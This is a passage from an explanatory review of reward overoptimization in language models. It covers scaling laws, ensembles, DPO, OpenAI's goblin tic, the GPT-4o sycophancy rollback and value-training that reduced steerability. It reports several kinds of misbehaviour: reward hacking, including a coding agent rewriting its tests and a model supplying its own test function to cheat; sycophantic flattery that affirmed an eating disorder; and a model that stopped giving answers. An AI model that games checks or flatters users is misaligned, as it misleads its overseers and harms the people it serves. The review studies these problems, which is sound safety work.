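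Measuring overoptimization with human judges would take a huge number of comparisons, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the gold reward. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90% of these to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and recorded both the proxy and gold rewards.

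The distance from the starting model, d, is the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting model's gold reward set to zero, two simple curves fit the gold reward. Setting the slope of each curve to zero gives the other rows.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Distance at the peak | α / (2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α² / (4β) | β × exp(α/β − 1) |

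Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the steering coefficient and the penalty weight elsewhere. α describes the early gain and β the later damage. If α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at d = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about the best of 150 answers. It falls back to its starting value at d = 4, which would require picking the best of 24 million answers.

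Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000. This makes the curve more convincing than one fitted after the fact. The curve for reinforcement learning can't be right very near the start, where its slope is infinite.

Larger proxies did better because the damage constant β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, while α stayed nearly constant in reinforcement learning. Training proxies on more comparisons also raised the gold reward and reduced overoptimization, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization because it started out better. Its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller model's, and the gap between proxy and gold rewards was also nearly the same.

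Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods optimize, because a model can change a great deal in ways that affect neither the proxy reward nor the gold reward. At equal proxy reward, the two methods' results looked more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold reward.

Gao and colleagues attribute the shortfall in early gains mostly to regressional Goodhart and the later decline mostly to extremal Goodhart. Kwa and colleagues reach a compatible explanation by analyzing the tails of the error distribution. If the errors have light tails, they couldn't cause a decline while being independent of quality, so they must depend on it. Strong optimization may activate features that the proxy scores highly but people dislike.

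The gold reward in these experiments is a model with the same architecture as the proxies, and it labels every pair without noise. Any mistake it shares with human judges, such as giving high scores to answers that only look right, counts as quality. The experiments therefore measure the damage from imitating the gold model imperfectly, but not the damage from the gold model's own faults.

### How much pressure the data can support

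Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the largest possible gain grows in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the trainer allows.

Their theory treats the gold rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A given prompt makes a fraction p of all answers relevant. Two limits then apply:

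- The push can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K). This is the familiar cost of shifting a bell curve: moving it by λ standard deviations takes a KL divergence of λ²/2.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer. The best that anyone can do is pick the top answer among those 2pM, and its expected advantage is at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

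The smaller limit applies. If K is well below log(pM), the trainer doesn't use all the information in the comparisons. If K is well above it, the data can't support further gain, and the extra pressure can only exploit the proxy's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise setting K near log(pM), which grows at the same rate as log M.

For best-of-n, K is about log n − 1, so this advice means that n should grow in proportion to M. Twice as many comparisons justify drawing twice as many answers. If p were 0.01 and M were 100,000, K would be 6.9 and n about 2,700.

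To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as gold and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and found the n with the highest gold reward. They then checked how that peak grew with M. For the smallest proxy, the fits were as follows (an R² of 1 is a perfect fit):

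| Peak gain grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

Gains from more data clearly shrink fast. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons multiplies the data by 500 but √log M by only 1.4. It is less certain whether √log M or log M fits better. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). For the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, √log M had a small but statistically significant advantage. Exponential tilting, approximated by reweighting the same answers, gave similar results to best-of-n.

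The advice about K has less support than the formula for the peak, because the experiments fitted how high the gold reward rose, not the K at which it peaked. The largest n allowed a K of only about 8, while log M reached 12.6, so the rule's limit was often out of range unless p is small, and nobody has measured p. I'd use the rule to decide how K should change as a dataset grows, and choose a starting K by testing against held-out human judgments. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and full policy training to future work.

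### Caricature or something unrelated

A falling gold reward doesn't show whether the outputs exaggerate the target or have little to do with it.

The outcome depends on which outputs the reward model overrates most. If those are the outputs with the most surface markers of the target, optimization produces caricature. This happens easily because tilting already raises any feature correlated with the score, and a reward model that scores the marker directly raises it further. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) lists repetitive, wordy and stylistically exaggerated text among the typical results. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe experiments in which replies grew longer over training as models padded them with repeated statements and empty phrases. They attribute this to compression, in which a single score can't represent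 everything people value in an answer and gives too much weight to features that are easy to detect, such as length or agreement with the user.

If the reward model's largest errors are on outputs without the target's features, optimization produces something other than caricature. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that rewrites the tests its program is supposed to pass, which is not an exaggerated form of good programming. Another example would be a string of tokens that happens to get a huge score, which would also be breakdown if the string made no sense.

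A reader who sees only the outputs could guess the target from a caricature, but not from an unrelated exploit. Moderate pressure probably makes caricature more likely, because it mostly reweights replies the base model already writes, and the reward model's errors on those replies tend to correlate with familiar features. Strong search, or an agent with access to its own tests, can reach outputs where the errors no longer correlate with those features. I don't know of an experiment that has followed one model from caricature to unrelated exploits.

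### A model rewarded for sounding like a lawyer

Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B on a reward based only on surface markers. The reward counted legal citations, legal jargon and total words, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, after standardising each count and capping it at three standard deviations. The model had to answer yes-or-no legal questions and end with a line stating its answer, but the reward did not depend on whether the model gave an answer or whether it was right.

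During training, the proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed close to zero. On 320 test questions the changes were large:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Citations per reply | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per reply | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Words per reply | 107 | 193 |
| Replies that state an answer | 90% | 11% |
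| Right answers, out of all questions | 50% | 7% |

The average true reward stayed fairly flat, so someone tracking only that number would have missed that the model had almost stopped answering. Before training, 50% of its answers were right and 40% were wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, it was right 7% of the time, wrong 4% of the time and gave no answer the other 89%, for an average of about 0.03.

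Sahoo and Shenk interpret the result as learned evasion and name it after Saul Goodman, a fictional lawyer. They also prove that never answering is optimal under such a reward. But their proof assumes that a model can write equally long and lawyerly text with or without an answer, in which case adding an answer to a long reply doesn't lower its reward. A simpler explanation is that replies grew until the limit of 256 tokens cut them off before the answer line. The reward increased with length up to about 308 words, which is more than the limit allows. The researchers say their data can't distinguish between the two explanations, but that a test with a higher limit would.

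Among the replies that stated an answer, 66% were right, up from 56%. But only about 35 replies stated one, and in a smaller test set the figure fell to 1 in 5. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model's legal reasoning changed.

The outputs are partly a caricature of legal writing, though a mild one. Citations and jargon distinguish legal writing, and both increased about tenfold, but the average reply still had fewer than one citation. The largest change relative to normal variation was in length, which isn't specific to lawyers. The same reward also led to missing answers in these replies, an unrelated failure that doesn't exaggerate anything about legal reasoning.

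Saturation also ruined a measure meant to detect the problem. Sahoo and Shenk built a score for how lawyerly a reply looks, but it depended almost entirely on length. Once nearly every reply reached the length limit, the score was close to its maximum for both right and wrong replies. Detecting the problem requires a monitor that measures something the reward doesn't.

The experiment is an extreme case, with one model, one training run and a hand-made reward that does not measure quality. A learned reward model usually tracks quality to some extent, so the gold reward can rise before it falls.

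### Averaging several reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores cancels some of the error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how far this goes. For J judges whose errors have equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, the average score is as accurate as that of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Ten judges with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 1.8 independent ones, and no number of such judges is worth more than 2.

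In the selection example, 50% of the extra score was real with one judge. Averaging ten judges with independent errors would raise this to 91%, but only to 65% if their errors had a correlation of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab cite earlier experiments in which ensembles reduced overoptimization, especially when the members already differed before they were fine-tuned as reward models. Optimization could still exploit errors that all members shared.

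Disagreement between judges is an unreliable warning of error because it reveals only the errors they don't share. If every judge overrates long replies by the same amount, that error causes no disagreement. Afrin and Shihab prove that the scores alone can't expose such an error, because the judges would give the same scores if long replies really were better. Detecting it requires some outside measure of quality. An ensemble of judges may therefore protect least against caricature, since judges trained on similar comparisons are all likely to overrate the markers of a trait.

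### Lowering the reward where it is uncertain

Pessimism means reducing the reward for outputs that the reward model can't judge confidently. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several existing rules follow from one formula:

pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of exp(−r/β))

The average is over plausible values of the reward r, such as an ensemble's scores, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose two reward models give an answer scores of 1 and 3. With a very large β, the formula gives their mean, 2. At β = 1 it gives 1.57, and at β = 0.1 it gives 1.07, close to the lower score. A weaker KL penalty calls for more caution, which makes sense because stronger optimization exploits errors more. Another common rule, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, approximates the same formula.

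Pessimism based on disagreement can't detect shared errors either. Another form of caution, keeping a model close to its starting point, can backfire. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more conservative training on a fixed dataset led to more reward hacking when reasoning models later trained on fresh outputs. Developers had assumed that staying close to the starting point would make a model safer in that later stage.

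### Stopping early and collecting new comparisons

The simplest remedy is to stop near the peak of the gold reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but did not measurably raise the gold reward. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

To stop at the right time, trainers need to measure true quality during training, for example with regular human ratings. Optimization also has to improve the model for a while, which did not happen with Sahoo and Shenk's model. Its accuracy on a small test set was 50% at step 15 and 33% at step 45, out of 476 steps.

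Fresh comparisons can move the peak further out. If developers divide a run of total distance d into k equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one, Gao and colleagues' curve predicts a gold reward of

k × (d/k) × (α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With β = 0.2 and d = 5, four rounds add about 1.4. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up. Retraining doesn't reduce the part of the problem due to α, because new data of the same quality has the same random errors. Wang and colleagues describe later experiments in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

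### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

DPO, which learns from comparisons directly, relies on the tilting formula. If q is the best distribution under a KL penalty of weight β, rearranging the formula gives the reward that would have produced it:

r(y) = β × log(q(y) / p0(y)) + β × log Z

DPO puts this expression into the reward model's loss. The term with Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels, and the loss depends only on

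gap = β × [log(q(chosen) / p0(chosen)) − log(q(rejected) / p0(rejected))]

The language model therefore acts as its own reward model, and the reward errors remain. The loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the answers that were compared. Suppose training cuts the chosen answer's probability to half its original value and the rejected answer's to a hundredth. The gap between their rewards rises by β × log 50 and the loss falls, although both answers have become less likely. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared, which may be good or bad.

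According to Wang and colleagues' survey, Rafailov and colleagues found in 2024 that quality under DPO and related methods rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, as it does under RLHF. The decline could begin before the model had finished one pass through its training data. Replies also grew longer, as they do with a separate reward model. The survey describes models that concentrated their probability on a few safe but unhelpful replies, so overoptimized DPO can reduce variety as well as quality.

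## Two personality traits that training exaggerated in ChatGPT

Sahoo and Shenk deliberately gave their model a flawed reward, and OpenAI has described two cases in which it accidentally did the same to ChatGPT, which has hundreds of millions of users. In one case ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins, and in the other it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Both problems began with a personality OpenAI wanted the model to have.

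### How a reward for playfulness produced goblins

ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy". Its system prompt (the hidden instructions that precede a conversation) described an "unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" who loves science and deflates pretension with playful language. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI also rewarded the model for replies that suited this personality.

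OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that users complained GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar after its launch in November 2025, so OpenAI checked the model's replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for both words to be included. The check found that "goblin" had become 175% more common since the launch and "gremlin" 52% more common, which OpenAI didn't find especially alarming.

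The habit was much stronger in GPT-5.4. This time OpenAI broke the mentions down by personality and found that Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, which works out to about 78 times as many mentions per response with Nerdy as without it. These figures don't show that training was responsible, because a prompt that asks for playful language could bring out fantasy creatures in a model without that training too.

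In an audit, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare replies to the same reinforcement learning tasks, some containing "goblin" or "gremlin" and some not. In 76.2% of the datasets, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for replies with these words.

That correlation has two possible explanations. The reward may have favoured the words themselves. Or it may have favoured playfulness, and the words became more common because replies with goblins were also more playful in other ways, just as exclamation marks become more common when training rewards warmth. Someone with access to the reward could test this by replacing "goblin" with a neutral noun in each reply and scoring it again.

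### Goblins without the Nerdy prompt

OpenAI applied the reward only to replies written under the Nerdy prompt. But during training, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the prompt as in replies with it. The absolute rates could still be far apart. For example, the rate might have gone from 1 in 100 replies to 1 in 10 with the prompt, and from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 without it. Training would produce this pattern if it raised the logit of "goblin" by the same amount in every context, since that multiplies a rare word's probability by about the same factor everywhere.

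OpenAI infers that the habit transferred from the Nerdy training and suggests that a feedback loop then strengthened it. In this loop, rewarded replies contained creature words, so the model used those words more often, and some of its output became examples for SFT. OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's SFT data and found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The search confirms that creature words were in the SFT data, but it doesn't show how much of the habit the loop caused.

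Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tested this kind of spread in two small open models. They generated replies to ordinary requests under a prompt that required a goblin in every answer, and kept the replies that included one. They then fine-tuned models on these replies paired with a different system prompt, and counted mentions of goblins under that prompt and under others.

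With "You are a helpful assistant" attached, the habit spread widely to other prompts. Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56% of replies under that prompt and in 39% on average under the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60% and 51%. When the researchers instead attached the opening sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, the habit was mostly limited to that prompt, where the rate was 62 percentage points higher than under the rest.

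The proposed explanation is that a model has a default persona that influences its behaviour under every prompt. Training under a prompt that evokes a persona close to the default changes what is shared across prompts, while training under a prompt that evokes a more distant one mostly changes behaviour specific to that prompt. Across 120 fine-tuned models covering four habits, the habit tended to stay more confined when the two personas' activations were further apart before training (correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama).

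A habit trained under one system prompt can spread to others if the model first learned it without a system prompt. In one experiment, averaged over three system prompts, goblins appeared in 63.8% of replies under the training prompt and 0.4% under other prompts. When the model had first learned the habit with no system prompt, the same training led to rates of 72.8% and 68.0%. The first stage alone had already raised the rate under other prompts to 46.4%.

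These results make it more plausible that the feedback loop made goblins noticeable outside Nerdy. If creature-filled replies enter the general training data, the model learns the habit in its default persona, and later persona training can strengthen it everywhere. The results don't rule out direct transfer, since even 0.4% may be a large relative increase for a word that ordinary replies hardly ever contain. Fine-tuning on examples that all mention goblins is also much cruder than OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

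Zhao and colleagues found a way to limit the spread. They add a KL penalty, but measure it under the default prompt instead of the training prompt:

loss = task loss under the training prompt + KL(original model ‖ trained model) under the default prompt

For the models trained as a "helpful assistant", this cut the goblin rate under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% in Qwen and from 51% to 6% in Llama. The rate under the training prompt went up slightly.

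In reinforcement learning, the penalty nearly eliminated an unwanted behaviour rather than just confining it. The researchers trained Qwen on programming problems with a loophole that let it pass by supplying its own test function. After ordinary training, it cheated in 49.8% of answers, and in 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. With the penalty, it cheated in 0.2% or less under all four prompts tested, including the one used in training, and accuracy under the training prompt was 44.2% instead of 45.4%. A similar penalty might therefore have kept the goblins out of Nerdy, but nobody has tested whether it would also have removed the playfulness that OpenAI wanted.

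### Why GPT-5.5 still had the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favoured creature words and filtered such words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy option, and it still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex that suppresses the habit without changing the model's weights. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reproduces the instruction, which begins "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons" and makes an exception for creatures that are clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who like the goblins.

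The instruction became public before OpenAI's explanation did, and outsiders tried to reproduce the habit. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a blog post, reports ten replies per model to each of several short prompts. GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" all ten times when asked for a creature beginning with G, and it never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post presents these results as evidence against RLHF as the cause, and an update links to OpenAI's report.

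The tests were too small and of the wrong kind. If goblins turn up in 1 reply in 100, ten replies will contain none about 90% of the time, and a one-word answer is too short to contain a metaphor. Large samples of ordinary use are more informative. The post mentions that Arena, a site where people compare models, had plotted the frequency of creature words in its own traffic and confirmed the trend. One commenter who had asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour saw goblins in every other turn.

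Arena's data can confirm the habit but not its cause. To establish the cause, outsiders would need two training runs that differ only in the Nerdy reward, and another two that differ only in whether the SFT data contain the creature words. Testing the repair requires a model trained from the start without the reward or the creature words, and OpenAI didn't yet have one when it published the report.

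### Caricature with the prompt, tic without it

A caricature exaggerates a feature that really does set its subject apart, and the goblins under the Nerdy prompt fit that definition fairly well. Programmers have long joked about gremlins and gnomes in their machines, so a nerdy mentor would probably mention such creatures a little more than most people do. The model apparently mentioned them far more. Pigeons are harder to explain this way. Confirming the exaggeration would require comparing the model's writing with that of real nerdy mentors, which OpenAI didn't do.

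When the prompt asked for a nerd, the reward led to a caricature of one. The same reward also led ChatGPT to mention goblins in ordinary answers, where there was no requested personality to exaggerate. These mentions are closer to what *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a verbal tic, a recurring expression only weakly tied to what the reply needs to communicate.

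### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophancy case came a year earlier and did more harm. OpenAI wanted to make the default personality of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, more intuitive and effective. OpenAI had already instructed its models not to be sycophantic in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how they should behave.

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a few days later, adds that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

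Changing the weights on the rewards is enough to do this, even if the rewards themselves stay the same. In an invented example, a flattering reply scores 1 point lower than a candid one on the primary reward and 2 points higher on the thumbs reward.

| Weight of primary reward | Weight of thumbs reward | Advantage of the flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.8 + 0.4 = −0.4 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.6 + 0.8 = +0.2 |

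As optimization pressure increases, training with the first weights makes flattery rarer, while training with the second makes it more common.

### Why the tests missed it

Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, asked experts to try the model, and gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy. Some of the experts felt the model was slightly off. The users in the A/B test liked it, and OpenAI launched it.

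Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. They report that the update, known internally as HH, stood out among several candidates because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

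The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI said its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss it.

The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the problem because, like the new reward, it largely measured whether users liked the replies. A version that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well on both. The experts' unease was the only evidence that didn't depend on user approval, and OpenAI later said it had been wrong to override their concerns.

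### What users saw, and the rollback

OpenAI acknowledged that the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. When a user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test, first reported by Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, which ChatGPT supplied. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company had deployed a model that "so clearly has different goals than they want for it".

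The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst effects, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to block launches over behaviour problems even when A/B results are good.

The previous version, known as GG, was a weak remedy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic, and that OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost gains in maths, science and coding. The next default model, GPT-5, arrived in August and was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. OpenAI's first statement had also promised to let users choose among several default personalities, the kind of feature that later included Nerdy.

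### Why users' approval can favour agreement

Well before this update, people were already more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found this pattern in existing human preference data, and found sycophancy in all five assistants tested.

Shapira and colleagues, whose rule predicts which features a push will amplify, also worked out when a reward model picks up a bias toward agreeing with users. They consider all pairs of replies in which one agrees with a user's mistake and the other corrects it, and average the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. If the reward model can fit the raters' preferences exactly, it scores agreement higher on average if and only if the average log-odds are positive.

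A reward model can favour correction even when most agreeing replies beat it, because a few strong rejections can outweigh many mild preferences for flattery. Suppose ten agreeing replies are each compared with the same correction. Nine of them win 60% of the time, a log-odds of 0.41 each, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1% of the time, a log-odds of −4.6. The average is about −0.09, so the reward model favours correction.

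Feedback from users may contain too few of those rejections. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because someone who holds a mistaken belief is unlikely to mark down a reply that agrees with it. The thumbs buttons in ChatGPT collect this kind of rating. The theory supports OpenAI's explanation but doesn't prove it, because the theory concerns comparisons between two replies and a thumbs-up applies to only one.

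A 2026 study with 2,405 participants, described in Wu and colleagues' review, also helps explain the A/B result. Validating advice made people surer that they were right and less willing to repair a conflict, but they still preferred the validating assistants and trusted them more.

Optimizing for preferences doesn't always increase sycophancy. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports that when researchers used Starling, a public reward model, to pick the best of N replies, feedback on users' work became less sycophantic as N grew. So OpenAI's explanation needs evidence about the reward it actually used.

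### Exaggerated support and lost honesty

The flattery fits the definition of caricature. OpenAI wanted the model to be supportive, and described the result as "overly supportive but disingenuous". Supportive people praise others more than neutral people do, and the model gave much more praise than supportive people do.

Agreement with false beliefs and bad plans is less clearly an exaggeration of support. A supportive friend may be no more likely than a stranger to endorse a harmful diet, and if so, endorsing one doesn't exaggerate support. The model has lost some of its honesty, which is a separate trait. Warmth and this kind of agreement can still increase together. In another experiment that Wu and colleagues summarise, researchers fine-tuned five models to sound warmer, and error rates on consequential tasks rose by 10 to 30 percentage points. The warmer models also affirmed false beliefs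 more often, especially when the user expressed sadness.

Counting compliments would therefore measure only part of the change. Outside researchers would need access to HH and GG to check the rest. They would ask both versions the same questions, with and without a sign that the user believes something false. People who hadn't written the questions would judge praise and accuracy separately. Neither of OpenAI's statements gives a sycophancy rate for either version.

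Finding the cause would require retraining HH with one change removed at a time. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, saying only that each change "may have played a part". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer internal conclusion, that the training had put too much weight on conversations users liked. If that is right, removing the thumbs reward alone should eliminate most of the increase in sycophancy. If the changes mattered only in combination, removing any one of them might have the same effect.

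## Training a model toward one side of a value disagreement

Reasonable people disagree about many values, such as how far an employee should defer to a manager. Training a model toward one side of such a disagreement can cause default collapse, in which its answers to neutral prompts come to express only that side. It can also reduce in-context steerability, the model's ability to take the other side when a prompt asks for it. For example, an assistant can suggest meat dishes by default and still be steerable, but it has lost steerability if it keeps suggesting them after the user mentions being vegan.

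In October 2026, Dierking and colleagues measured both effects by training models toward one side of a disagreement with increasing pressure.

### Six scales and a worked question

The questions come from *CDEval* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. GPT-4 wrote them, and research students checked and corrected them. Each question offers two actions, which represent opposite ends of one of six scales from Geert Hofstede's research on cultural differences between countries.

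| Scale | Low end | High end |
|---|---|---|
| Power distance | Everyone has an equal voice and may question authority | Leaders have more say and others defer to them |
| Individualism | Loyalty to the group comes first | Personal choice and goals come first |
| Uncertainty avoidance | Flexibility and comfort with ambiguity | Predictability and clear structure |
| Achievement | Cooperation, care and quality of life | Competition, status and material success |
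| Long-term orientation | Tradition and present benefits | Persistence and thrift for future benefits |
| Indulgence | Social norms limit enjoyment | People are free to enjoy life |

One question about uncertainty avoidance asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Dierking and colleagues put each question to a model in three ways:

- **Default:** the prompt gives the question and the two actions, and mentions no perspective.
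- **Steering:** the prompt also states a principle, such as a preference for predictability, and orders the model to follow it even if it would otherwise choose differently. A second prompt does the same with the opposite principle.
- **Recognition:** the prompt states one of the principles and asks which action fits it better, regardless of what the model would choose. Again, a second prompt uses the opposite principle.

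A question counts as steerable only if the model picks the detailed plan when told to value predictability and the open itinerary when told to value flexibility. Recognition also requires both answers to be right. A model that guessed at random would pass about a quarter of the questions, and one that always picked the same action would pass none.

The researchers also removed the two actions from the test questions and asked for a few sentences instead. Another model rated these answers from 1 to 7. In the figures below, 4 is balanced and 7 is full agreement with the trained side or, under steering, the requested side.

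### Three ways to push harder

The researchers trained one copy of the model toward each end of each scale, making twelve runs per training set-up. The set-ups were SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4; DPO on GPT-4.1 mini; and RLHF on Llama. They trained only on multiple-choice questions. They kept all questions about work and family for testing, along with a third of the questions on other topics.

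They increased the pressure by training for longer, up to three passes through the data. In DPO and RLHF they also weakened the KL penalty, which raises λ. In RLHF they also varied how one-sided the preference data were, with the labels favouring the trained side on 100%, 75% or 55% of the questions. The same λ can represent different pressure in DPO and RLHF, so the settings are comparable only within one method.

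### Neutral answers change first

Under SFT, all three models chose the trained side on nearly every new question when the prompt was neutral, after only a small fraction of the first pass through the data. Steerability fell more slowly. The table gives averages over Llama's twelve runs.

| Training updates | Steerable multiple-choice questions | Free-form rating, neutral prompt | Free-form rating, opposing side requested |
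|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88% | 4.00 | 6.28 |
| 48 | 27% | 5.54 | 5.94 |
| 1,314 | 0.7% | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| End of training | 0.9% | 6.09 | 5.12 |

(The neutral rating starts at exactly 4 because each scale has one run toward each end, so any initial lean cancels out.)

One pass takes roughly 440 to 510 updates, so multiple-choice steerability had fallen to 27% after about a tenth of the first pass. Steerability ended far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the models chose the trained side whichever principle the prompt gave. The effect spread to topics absent from training. On questions about work and family, the final models chose the trained side 99% of the time, and only 1% of questions were steerable.

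The models kept the ability to take the other side longer in free-form answers than in multiple-choice ones. After 1,314 updates, Llama picked the trained action on almost every multiple-choice question, even when told to follow the opposing principle. Its free-form answers under that instruction still leaned toward the opposing side, with an average of 4.89. In GPT-4.1 mini, free-form steerability stayed high until the last two saved copies. The models therefore probably learned, in part, a habit of choosing one kind of option, and the multiple-choice scores exaggerate how much of the ability they had lost.

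The DPO results show that a model can have a firm default and remain steerable. At every λ, nearly all answers to neutral prompts took the trained side, but steerability stayed above 80% at λ = 0.5 and fell below 25% at λ = 20.

The RLHF results are harder to interpret. As λ rose from 5 to 1,000, the share of neutral questions on which the model took the trained side rose from 52% to 92%, and multiple-choice steerability fell faster at higher λ. In free-form answers, however, models trained at lower λ were less steerable in the end, with a rating of 4.31 at λ = 10 and 5.38 at λ = 1,000.

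This may be because this version of RLHF only compares the two listed actions with each other, so nothing stops their combined probability from falling. That probability ended at 19% at λ = 10, the lowest of any setting. About a third of free-form answers were also malformed, both at λ = 10 and at the strongest settings. Some of these models had apparently begun to break down, so their one-sided values may not fully explain why they became less steerable.

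### Failure to recognise the other side, or refusal to take it

A model that doesn't recommend an open itinerary may be unable to recognise which answer the principle of flexibility calls for, or it may recognise that answer and still not give it. The recognition questions are meant to show which explanation is correct.

In Llama, recognition fell from 76% to 11% during SFT, and steering rarely worked on questions where recognition had failed. On a smaller set of questions, the models passed the recognition test but failed the steering test, as expected if they were refusing. Dierking and colleagues conclude that most of the loss occurs where recognition also fails.

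They then trained the collapsed Llama models on recognition questions alone, using both principles for each question. Recognition rose to 94% and steerability to 95%. Free-form steerability reached 6.63, higher than before any training. The models still chose the trained side on 90% of neutral questions, but this rate fell to 35% in the run trained toward short-term orientation.

This quick recovery suggests that the models never lost their knowledge of the other side. A recognition score of 11% is below chance, so the models probably gave the same action for both principles on most questions. A model that had learned to ignore the principle would get the same score, even if it still understood both sides. Recognition training teaches a model to base its answer on a stated principle, which steering also requires. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that the similar wording of the two kinds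 of prompt may explain part of the recovery.

A second experiment casts more doubt on the idea that lost recognition causes lost steerability. It used Pew survey questions on which very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans hold opposing majority views. One-sided SFT lowered steerability from 46% to 31%, but recognition rose from 13% to 33%. If lost recognition were the cause, recognition should have fallen too.

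Recognition training still helped on these questions, raising steerability to 66% and leaving the trained default at 90%. So the evidence that a little extra training can restore steerability is stronger than the evidence for any explanation of why it works.

### How a slight majority can grow

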